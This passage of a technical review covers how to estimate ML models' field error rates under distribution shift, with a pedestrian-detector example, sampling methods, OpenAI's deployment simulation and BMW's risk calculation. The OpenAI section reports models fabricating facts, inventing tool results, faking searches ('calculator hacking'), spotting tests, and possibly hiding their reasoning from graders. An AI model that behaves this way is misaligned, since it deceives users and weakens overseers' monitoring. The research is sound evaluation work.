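Mandoline avoids the explosion by comparing the test and the field only on the answers to yes-or-no questions about each example. Engineers write these questions, called "slicing functions", to describe how they expect use to differ from the test. An answer can come from recorded data, such as whether it was night, or from a rough rule, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not".

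It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled test set into two parts.
2. Apply the slicing functions to both parts and to the unlabelled field data.
3. State which pairs of slices are related and, if known, how often each function gives the wrong answer.
4. Use the first part and the field data to fit a weight for each pattern of answers, with a version of KLIEP. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term for each slice and one for each related pair.
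5. Calculate the weighted error rate on the second part.

In the running example, the slices would be "night" and "rain". If the engineer states that they are related, the model has enough terms to reproduce all four weights in the table. If not, the fitted weights still match the 34% of field encounters at night and the 11% in rain, but the association between night and rain stays as it was in the test. Rainy nights get a share of about 3% instead of 5%, and the estimated error rate is 1.68%. Keeping the test's association is the same kind of mistake as treating conditions as independent.

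Chen and colleagues evaluated the method by estimating the accuracy of models on data whose labels they knew but withheld from the estimators. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, they set the share of blurry images to 1% in the labelled data and 30% in the target data, and the only slice was whether an image was blurry. In CivilComments, where a model identifies toxic online comments, they changed how often the comments mentioned eight identity groups. In the third test, they used SNLI, which has sentence pairs from one genre, to predict the accuracy of eight language models on MNLI, which has many genres. The slices were the model's answer and how uncertain it was.

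| Method | CelebA | CivilComments | SNLI to MNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No weighting | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 |
| Classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| Least-squares fitting | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points of accuracy, and those for CelebA are for the larger of two networks. The CelebA test is almost the same calculation as the weighted sum over cells. The network was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones, and 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91% gives 95.6%, its actual accuracy on the target. This result shows how well weighting works when someone knows exactly what has changed. On CivilComments, the classifier did better without this information, and Mandoline's error was 0.10 points when crude keyword rules replaced the recorded identity labels.

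The transfer from SNLI to MNLI is more like a real deployment, because nobody designed the difference between the datasets around the slices. Mandoline's error of 3.6 points is smaller than the alternatives' errors but would be far too large for the pedestrian detector, whose whole error rate is 1.79%. When Chen and colleagues scored the same models on a simpler two-way question, Mandoline's average error was 1.6 points. The three other weighting methods had errors of 3.3 to 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points without weighting.

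The choice of slices matters a great deal. In a harder test, the target data contained a kind of sentence pair that was rare in the labelled data. With one slice, the error was 16.9 points. Adding three more sets of slices reduced it to 5.9, and adding the output of a classifier that told the two datasets apart reduced it further to 0.6. In practice, engineers would have no target labels, so they couldn't tell how large their error was. The labelled data in this test also included 1% of the target dataset, without which some kinds of target example might have been missing entirely.

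### Removing test examples to match operation

*Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) describes another method, which in effect gives every test example a weight of either 0 or 1. It looks for the smallest set of test examples to remove so that the rest resemble the inputs met in operation, then measures safety performance again on the rest.

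The method compares the test set with the data seen in operation using the values of the network's neurons. While the system operates, it counts how often the value of each chosen neuron falls into each of several bins. It needs to store only these histograms, so nobody has to save or label images of the public. An integer program, a kind of optimisation with yes-or-no variables, then selects which removable test examples to keep. In the final set, the share of examples in each bin of each chosen neuron must be within a tolerance ε of the share in operation.

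Cheng and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 neurons from layers near the output and an ε of 0.01. They gave the test set too many sevens, eights and nines, and used 5,300 other images, with far fewer of those digits, as the operational data. Choosing which examples to remove, from 7,000 to 20,000 candidates, usually took less than 15 minutes. In most experiments, the removals brought the test set's mix of digits closer to the mix in operation. They didn't check whether the error rate on the reduced test set was also closer to the true error rate in operation, so the safety estimate remains unvalidated.

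Matching each neuron's histogram separately doesn't ensure that combinations of neuron values match, just as the right totals for night and rain don't ensure the right share of rainy nights.

Removing examples also wastes data. To match the field mix exactly, the company could keep all 200 rainy-night encounters in the pedestrian detector's test set but only 3,800 of the others. The standard error would then be 0.21 points, compared with 0.18 if the company kept all 10,000 encounters and weighted them.

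### When class frequencies change instead

Under label shift, class frequencies change, but the inputs within each class look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients are ill, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. A given symptom is then more likely to mean pneumonia, so the relation between input and correct answer has changed, and the covariate-shift correction doesn't apply.

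The correction for label shift weights each test example by the frequency of its class in use divided by its frequency in the test. The frequencies in use are unknown, but Lipton and colleagues derive them from the model's outputs. To take an invented example, suppose the only symptom is a cough, and that a very simple model diagnoses pneumonia in everyone who coughs. In the test, 10% of people have pneumonia. Of those, 80% cough, and so do 20% of the others. In use, half of all people cough. If s is the share of people in use who have pneumonia, then

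0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.5

so s is 50%. The weights are 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for ill people and 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for healthy ones. With more classes, the same step becomes a system of linear equations, which one solves by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class.

The test set must contain every class that occurs in use, and the model's answers must differ enough between classes. Solving for s means dividing by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an error of one percentage point in the share of people who cough becomes an error of 1.7 points in s. If ill people coughed only slightly more often than healthy ones, the same error could become ten or twenty points. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) shows that treating estimated class weights as exact makes later confidence statements unreliable: intervals meant to have 90% confidence systematically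 fell short of that level, even though the weight estimates were unbiased. To avoid this, the paper constructs confidence regions for the weights.

The same data can give quite different error rates under the two assumptions. The cough model misclassifies 20% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, so under label shift its error rate remains 20%. Under covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia stays the same as in the test, at 31% for people with a cough and 3% for people without one. Half of all people now cough, and the model misclassifies 69% of them and 3% of the rest, so its error rate is 36%.

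The unlabelled data cannot show which figure is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this more generally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. One can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only with assumptions about the shift that are strong enough to determine the correct answers in use. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

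For the pedestrian detector, covariate shift is usually the better assumption when the weather or light changes. Pedestrians look different at night, so label shift doesn't hold. The choice matters less for clear images, where the input determines the label, because both assumptions can then be true, and when they are, they give the same error rate.

### How weighting compares with confidence-based estimates

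Most of the recent methods for estimating performance without field labels use the confidence score that a model outputs with each answer. The simplest method uses the model's average confidence on field inputs as its estimated accuracy. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. However, a model calibrated on test data often becomes overconfident when conditions change.

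Garg and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test examples below it equals the test error rate. Their estimate of the field error rate is the share of field examples below the same threshold. For the pedestrian detector, 1.24% of test encounters would be below the threshold. If 2% of field encounters were below it, the estimate would be 2%. The method assumes that the share below the threshold still matches the error rate in the field, so it would miss errors in a condition where the detector is confidently wrong.

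The experiments covered image and text datasets with many kinds of shift. On new photographs collected in a similar way to ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the average error was 0.8 points for the threshold method and 6.5 for importance weighting. On satellite images from other times and regions, the errors were 2.7 and 4.3 points. When the new data contained subtypes of objects that were missing from training, the threshold method was wrong by 7 to 18 points and weighting by 22 to 32. However, this version of weighting calculated the weights only from the model's confidence, so these results are weak evidence about weights based on well-chosen conditions.

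Weighting did much better on data with fewer features. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, tested models that predict outcomes such as income and employment from US census records. Using data from all 50 states, they trained the models on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018. They evaluated 959 combinations of model and dataset, with more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 records. The table gives each estimator's average error, divided by the standard error expected in a batch of that size. Random variation alone would give about 0.8.

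| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test result, unchanged | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Change in average confidence | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Weights and confidence combined | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The combined method first estimates importance weights with a classifier, as described above. It then uses the weights to recalibrate the model's confidence for the field data and averages the result over the field inputs. This gives smoother estimates than weighting the errors directly, because a single heavily weighted error moves the estimate less. The method still requires covariate shift and a test set that covers the field, and Białek and colleagues expect it to work best with few features. When performance had changed little, the unadjusted test result was accurate enough.

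*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the confidence-based approach more widely. It compares ten methods that need no field labels, none of them importance weighting, on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. It scores each method on how well it ranks the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Most methods did well on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise or blur. None of the ten reached 0.7 on either of two sets of wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, which is discouraging for anyone moving a fleet to another city.

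The methods also did badly when the new data came from a group that a model had learned to misclassify. In CelebA, models trained to recognise blond hair often learn to associate it with women, and label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Two of the ten methods ranked the models almost in reverse on photographs of blond men, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.83. If engineers know about such a group and have enough labelled examples of it, they can treat it as a cell in the weighted sum. The group's error rate is then measured from the labels, so the model's overconfidence can't distort it.

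Researchers are now trying to make confidence-based estimates less dependent on the tested model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, show that confidence-based methods tend to overestimate the performance of radar detectors when background reflections change. They instead measure the distance between the probabilities a detector outputs in use and the class frequencies in its training data, which gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on measured radar data. However, if targets became more common, this method would indicate errors even for a perfect detector.

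*LanePerf* (2025) adapts five estimators from image classification to lane detection and finds that they need substantial changes. An image classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a lane detector can report several lanes or none. The pedestrian detector presents the same difficulty, because it gives no confidence score to check when it misses a pedestrian.

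## Drawing test data from use instead of reweighting it

Reweighting reuses old test data. A company whose vehicles are already on the road can instead record the inputs they receive, draw a random sample and label only that sample. Software engineers call this operational testing. On average, the sample has the same mix of conditions as the field, so the share of wrong answers in it is an unbiased estimate of the field error rate. This method doesn't require defining cells, finding their frequencies or estimating weights.

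*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks. In its example, a hospital wants to adopt a network that classifies MRI images as malignant or benign. A foreign supplier trained the network on its own data, so the hospital needs to know how well the network works on local patients and equipment. The hospital can easily collect images, but labelling one may require a biopsy.

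Labels from the field also reveal changes that reweighting cannot correct for. For example, the field may include snow that the test set lacked, or a faint shape in fog may now be a pedestrian more often than before.

Data recorded in the field can support an error-rate estimate only if they include the component's errors. If vehicles save images only when the detector reports a pedestrian, the sample will contain no missed pedestrians, and the estimated miss rate will be zero. Someone must also be able to determine the correct answer afterwards. Zang and colleagues point out that this is generally impossible for radar echoes in deployment.

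### The cost of a faithful sample

Suppose the company labels 1,000 random encounters from its fleet. The pedestrian detector will have missed about 18 of them, which gives an estimated miss rate of 1.79% with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. About 50 of the encounters will be from rainy nights, and the detector will have missed about five of those. Matching the precision of the reweighted test set would take about 5,300 labels, about 5,200 of them for encounters that the detector got right.

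A test sample that imitates use contains errors as rarely as use does, so most of its labels don't help developers improve the network. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, call this problem "imitation bias". A small sample can also make a network look too accurate. A network that is wrong 0.95% of the time has a 62% chance of making no errors in a random sample of 50, which would put its estimated accuracy at 100%.

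### Choosing a sample that resembles the field data

Li and colleagues try to get the same precision from fewer labels. One of their methods groups the field inputs by the network's confidence. The 80% of inputs with the highest confidence form the first group, the next 10% the second and the last 10% the third. These groups receive 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels, respectively. The estimate is the weighted sum of the groups' error rates.

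On MNIST's handwritten digits, this method needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Li and colleagues then trained three networks on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 8 and 0. These networks were wrong on more than a fifth of the test images, and the variance of the estimate was about three to four times that of random sampling. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If confidence has nothing to do with errors, the method multiplies the variance by

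0.8² / 0.2 + 0.1² / 0.4 + 0.1² / 0.4 = 3.25

because it spends a fifth of the labels on four fifths of the data. The method therefore works worst when a network is confidently wrong in its new surroundings, which is just when a company most needs the test.

Li and colleagues' main method uses the network's internal representation of each input instead of its confidence:

1. Run the network on all the unlabelled field inputs and record the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer, the layer just before the answer. Divide each neuron's range into 20 sections and calculate the share of inputs in each.
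2. Pick 30 inputs at random.
3. Form 300 random groups of five more inputs. Add the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the field data. The measure of closeness is cross-entropy, which is lowest when two distributions match, averaged over the neurons.
4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is large enough, then label it and calculate the plain error rate.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments with networks that read digits, predict steering angles from Udacity's driving images or recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Most samples had 35 to 180 inputs. The method's estimates had 38% to 71% of the variance of those from random sampling, so it needed about half as many labels on average. It still helped when the lighting in the driving images was changed or parts of them were covered. On ImageNet, 180 labels gave a standard error of just over two percentage points, compared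 with about three for random sampling. The saving was smallest, at about 30%, for the most accurate network, which got 98.7% of digits right. A safety-related detector would resemble that network more than the others.

Li and colleagues argue that the plain error rate in the method's sample is unbiased, but their argument requires the sample to match the field data on combinations of neuron values, whereas the algorithm matches each neuron separately. The probability of selecting each input is also unknown, so nobody can correct the remaining bias. When Guerriero and colleagues tested the method with 200 labels, it was clearly more precise than random sampling in only one of five cases.

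### Favouring likely errors and correcting for it

A tester can also deliberately choose inputs that the component probably gets wrong. The raw error rate in the sample is then far too high, but the tester knows each input's probability of selection and can divide by it. For n draws from a pool of N field inputs, where each draw selects input i with probability πᵢ,

estimate = (1 / n) × sum over the errors found of 1 / (N × πᵢ)

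Under random sampling, every input's selection probability πᵢ is 1/N and each error counts once. An error on an input with ten times that chance of selection counts a tenth as much. This factor is an importance weight, but the tester knows it exactly because they set the probabilities.

Suppose the company has 100,000 unlabelled encounters in the fleet's usual mix. It gives each one a suspicion score in proportion to the error rates from the earlier test: 1 for a dry day, 4 for a rainy day, 6 for a dry night and 20 for a rainy night. The scores add up to 358,000, so each draw picks a particular dry-day encounter with probability 1/358,000 and a particular rainy-night encounter with probability 20/358,000. On average, 1,000 draws give:

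| Cell | Encounters drawn | Misses found | Each miss counts as | Corrected misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 168 | 0.84 | 3.58 | 3.0 |
| Day-rain | 67 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Night-dry | 486 | 14.58 | 0.60 | 8.7 |
| Night-rain | 279 | 27.93 | 0.18 | 5.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 44.69 | | 17.9 |

The raw error rate is 4.5%, and the correction brings it back to 1.79%. The company finds two and a half times as many misses as it would in a random sample, including 28 on rainy nights instead of five.

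Selecting inputs in proportion to their probability of error gives the same variance as selecting them at random, because the heavy weight on each dry-day miss cancels the benefit of finding more misses on rainy nights. Selecting in proportion to the square root of that probability gives the lowest variance. In this example, it would reduce the variance by 24% but find only about 30 misses.

Wrong scores don't bias the estimate as long as every input that could be an error has some chance of selection, but they do make it unstable. One more dry-day miss than expected would raise the estimate by 0.36 points, compared with 0.1 points in a random sample.

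DeepEST, the method that Guerriero and colleagues propose, adapts as the labels come in:

1. Give each field input a suspicion score. It can come from low confidence, from either of two measures of how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with training, or from a combination of confidence and one of these measures.
2. Draw one input at random and label it.
3. Draw each further input by score with 80% probability, and otherwise at random. The scores take effect once the sample includes a sufficiently suspicious input, for example one with confidence below 0.7.
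4. After each draw, estimate the number of errors in the whole pool. This is the number found earlier plus, if the new input is an error, 1 divided by its probability of selection. Divide the total by the size of the pool.
5. Average these estimates over all the draws.

The random draws in step 3 limit the damage from bad scores by giving every remaining input at least a fifth of the chance it would have under random sampling. Step 4 can therefore scale up a new error at most five times as much as it would under random sampling.

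Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five networks. Each trial sampled from a dataset's 10,000 test images and used 200 labels. In the table, a relative squared error below 1 means the estimate was more precise than one from random sampling.

| Dataset and network | True error rate | Errors found, random | Errors found, confidence | Errors found, combined | Relative squared error, confidence | Relative squared error, combined |
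|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, ConvNet5 | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

With confidence as the score, DeepEST found up to 23 times as many errors as random sampling, but its estimates were less precise in all five cases. With the combined score, it found fewer errors and gave much better estimates for three of the networks. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so less than roughly twofold differences in precision could be due to chance. The pools were standard test sets, which resemble the training data more closely than field data might.

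### Comparisons of sampling methods

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared random sampling, Li and colleagues' method, DeepEST and five other methods based on survey statistics in *DeepSample*. They ran 33,000 trials on 11 networks, with 50 to 800 labels each. The tasks were classifying images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and predicting steering angles from Udacity's images.

Two of the additions, stratified sampling and simple unequal sampling, did particularly well. Stratified sampling sorts the inputs into ten groups with similar scores and uses Neyman allocation to divide the labels among them, based on the spread of scores in each group. Simple unequal sampling uses the calculation in the worked example above. With 200 MNIST labels and confidence as the score, random sampling found 15 errors on average, stratified sampling 38, simple unequal sampling 70 and DeepEST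 81.

Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 rankings, and simple unequal sampling usually gave the best compromise between precision and the number of errors found. But random sampling was also in the top three in half of the precision rankings, and Guerriero and colleagues conclude that six of the eight methods were about equally precise. The other two, DeepEST and a two-stage method that picks a group and then an input within it, were less precise. On one steering network, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 0.4% for stratified sampling and 3.2% for DeepEST.

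Correcting for uneven sampling with weights can make an estimate unstable, as it did in the two-stage method. The estimate jumped whenever the sample included an error that the network had made with high confidence, because such an input was very unlikely to be selected and so had a very large weight. When the method used confidence as the score, its estimates for two of the three MNIST networks were worse with 800 labels than with 50.

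The image classifiers in these trials got between 5% and 43% of images wrong. A company whose detector misses 1.79% of pedestrians would need to check that the same ranking holds, and could reasonably use a random sample until it has checked.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated the comparison with 13 selection methods on 17 language models that classify program code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Only some of the earlier findings on images held. Scores based on the model's uncertainty worked well for finding errors early, while scores based on its internal representation gave more reliable accuracy estimates. Performance varied considerably between tasks and models.

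### Sampling only when accuracy seems to fall

Labelling a new sample every month wastes money if nothing has changed. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) proposes labelling a sample only when an automatic checker detects a drop in accuracy. The checker marks each of the network's answers as right or wrong without knowing the true label. If the network's estimated accuracy falls below 80%, or more than five points below the accuracy measured before release, the sampling method DeepEST selects a sample for people to label. The developers then use the new labels to retrain the network.

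They simulated eight rounds on MNIST, with 1,000 unlabelled images in each. From the fourth round, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the field data, which lowered the network's true accuracy from 86% to 70%. Their checker estimated 68% and triggered a sample of 500 images, which gave an estimate of 71%. After three rounds of new labels and retraining, accuracy had risen to 89% and the sampling stopped. Another checker, which used only the network and its training data, estimated 87% in the fourth round. It never triggered a sample, although true accuracy stayed near 70% for the remaining five rounds.

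The successful checker used extra information that suited this test. Its rules were based on the assumption that people entered digits on three different forms, one of which accepted only 1, 4 and 7 and another only 2 and 5. A 7 on the form for 2 and 5 was therefore an error. If Guerriero and colleagues had swapped 2 and 5 instead, these rules would not have detected it. A company that relies on such a checker should still label a small random sample regularly, because a checker that reports no errors may lack the rule needed to detect them.

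### Replaying conversations with a new language model

A company that runs a chatbot can sample test requests from its logs. The logs contain requests in the proportions in which users send them, so this draws from the operational profile without the company having to describe it first. A new model has no logs of its own, but the company can test it on requests that people sent to its predecessor.

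OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces such a method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove information that could identify the user.
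2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the predicted rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

OpenAI applied this method to its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In the main test, Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4. The table gives six of these rates per 100,000 replies.

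| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. But OpenAI reports that half of all predictions across the series were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate.

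OpenAI's established tests use "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave, and give very different rates from ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in reply to 6.7% of the challenging prompts, but in 0.11% of replies in ordinary use. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between two models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

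On Williams and colleagues' main statistical score, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption gave the closer prediction for 9 of the 20 behaviours. But the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, and these matter most when a company decides whether to release a model.

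The GPT-5.4 figures are also not quite predictions made before release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. They registered the new forecasts before looking at the results from use, but corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing those results.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. These conversations had the same mix of requests as real use, so any remaining difference from the real rates came from how the simulation ran the model. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software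 that generated the test replies and the software that ran ChatGPT. They have since removed this difference. A representative sample of inputs is therefore not enough if the component runs differently in the test.

The model can also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests.

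Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. An unreleased model can't safely repeat such actions on live systems, so another language model has to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model that compared each simulated session with the real one picked the simulated one as real in 11.6% of cases. After the tool simulator was given access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

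### Privacy, automated graders and changing users

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company may sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, requests from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Their rates describe only the remaining conversations, in which users may ask for different things than in the excluded ones.

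People outside the company usually can't see this data, so OpenAI tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 published with the participants' consent. Predictions from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the predictions were correct about which would misbehave less. This is better than guessing but too weak to support a claim about a particular rate.

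People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so automated graders label them. Grader errors matter most for rare behaviour. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000, it adds two cases per 100,000, which would be almost half the measured rate of 4.6 per 100,000 for extremist content. Comparing predictions with use can't reveal this error, because the same grader produced both figures. Random checks by people can reveal it, but they would also need to cover replies that the grader passed.

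Several of the graders also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. For example, they count a fabricated fact only if that reasoning indicates that the model doesn't believe it. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to hide it, the measured rate could fall without any change in behaviour.

The mix of requests changes as well. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although some of this may reflect OpenAI's own adjustments to the models. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, but that still wouldn't capture requests that people make only because the new model can do more.

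OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything less common than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for it afterwards, as DeepEST does. OpenAI's LASER also uses classifiers to pick out conversations worth evaluating. Any such method depends on guessing where the failures are. A failure in a conversation that looks harmless would be hard to find, and would carry a large weight in the estimate if found.

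Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, searches for failures that nobody has thought of by using reasoning models to examine how users respond to a model. This can identify new behaviours to measure, but it can't measure how often they occur, because users don't notice or complain about every error. For GPT-5.4, an automated audit of about 700,000 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, as Williams and colleagues assume, any kind it missed probably occurs in fewer than 3 in 100,000 replies.

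## BMW's calculation for a traffic-jam driving system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used during development and approval to estimate the system's risk. Few publications show such a calculation from start to finish, which Betschinske and colleagues criticise in their review.

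Werling and colleagues chose their examples for clarity and warn that this made the numbers somewhat less realistic. They generated some of the test results from a formula. The figures below therefore illustrate the method but are not evidence of how safe BMW's system is.

### From injuries to a permitted failure rate

The calculation starts with the rate at which human drivers severely injure or kill people. In the example, this rate comes from accident statistics and is 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The automated system must do better than this by a chosen safety factor. The comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

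The engineers then list hazard scenarios and give each one a share of the permitted risk. A scenario's risk is its rate per hour multiplied by the probabilities that the system reacts wrongly, that a collision follows and that the collision injures someone. Adding up these risks gives the same weighted sum as before, but with scenarios in place of cells and extended to include injuries.

Some scenarios are too rare to need a safety measure. In the example, a tree falls into the gap in front of the car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a severe injury. Even if the system never reacts, the risk of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate, and Werling and colleagues accept it.

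Their main example is more demanding. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the BMW must brake for it. This happens once in 50 hours, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. Showing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, and a test fleet would have to drive 100 million hours to meet them. Werling, in *Sensitivity Analysis within the Prospective Safety Integrity Framework*, gives the same reason for not relying on road tests of the complete system alone.

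### Influence factors and the screening experiment

ISO 21448 asks engineers to identify triggering conditions. Werling and colleagues prefer the term "influence factors" because they don't want to limit the model to conditions that are either present or absent. They model rain, for example, in millimetres per hour. They also record the distance at which each sensor detects the stopped vehicle, rather than just whether it does. A late detection may still let the car slow down enough to make the collision harmless, so counting every late detection as a failure would overstate the risk.

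Experts draw up a list of possible factors, and a screening experiment on a test track then shows which ones matter. The example has four:

| Factor | Low value | High value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offset of the stopped vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Angle of the stopped vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| Speed of the BMW | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

The team first measures the detection distance with all four factors at their low values, then raises one factor at a time. It runs each of the five combinations 20 times, for a total of 100 runs. Offset and speed have clear effects, while angle and rain seem to have none.

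The team then tries all 16 combinations of low and high values, six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too. They also narrow the confidence intervals by about a third, because every run now helps estimate the effect of every factor.

It is easy to see why the first experiment missed the angle, because Werling and colleagues reveal the formula that produced the results:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise

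Here y is the measured result, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for offset, angle and speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. The two terms with x₂ add up to −2x₂ × (1 + x₃), which is zero at low speed. The first experiment varied the angle only at low speed, so it could not have detected the angle's effect. Rain doesn't appear in the formula, so its apparent lack of effect is not evidence about real sensors.

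A company that tested the pedestrian detector one factor at a time would also get misleading results, because darkness and rain together raise the detector's miss rate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so for longer lists Werling and colleagues let experts rule out most interactions in advance. They rely on the "sparsity of effects" principle that a few factors and simple interactions usually explain most of a system's behaviour. This seems reasonable for typical detection distances but less so for rare failures, which may occur only under an unusual combination of conditions.

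### Fleet data and copulas

The engineers also need to know how common each value of each factor is. BMW's customer cars record how far stopped vehicles intrude into the lane, their offset and angle, and the speed of the BMW. Fitting a separate distribution to each of these four factors is simple, but drawing from them independently would lose any tendency of certain values to occur together. Multiplying the share of driving at night by the share in rain would likewise ignore any link between the two.

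Werling and colleagues preserve these associations with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a distribution to each factor.
2. Replace each recorded value with its percentile in that distribution.
3. Estimate how the percentiles of different factors are related. The "Gaussian" copula in the example does this with one correlation for each pair of factors.
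4. To generate a new encounter, draw a set of related percentiles and convert each one back into a value.

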